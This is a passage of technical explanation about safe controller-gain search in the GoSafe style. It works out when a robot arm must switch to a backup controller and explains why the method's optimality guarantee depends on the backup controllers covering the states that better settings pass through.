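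The program must switch to the backup controller while the arm still has room to stop. Suppose the backup controller needs 0.2 radians to stop the arm, which is moving at 5 radians per second, and the program checks the position every 2 milliseconds. The arm can travel 0.01 radians between checks, so the program must switch while at least 0.21 radians remain, plus a margin for sensor error and delay. Choosing this threshold requires a reliable upper bound on how far the state can move between checks.

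The backup must also work from the arm's state at that moment. Gains that are safe from rest and track a slow movement well may still fail to control a fast swing. If the search has learned about only a few states, it will interrupt many harmless runs. It may even reject the best gains, because they can take the arm through states that no earlier run has visited. GoSafe's guarantee of finding the global optimum therefore depends on the backup controllers covering the states that the better settings pass through.

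Many other applications lack these conditions. A painful electrical stimulus hurts the patient before anyone can switch it off, and a mobile operator that measures an antenna over a whole day learns of poor coverage only after users have experienced it. The search has to stay inside S when nobody can interrupt a trial in time.
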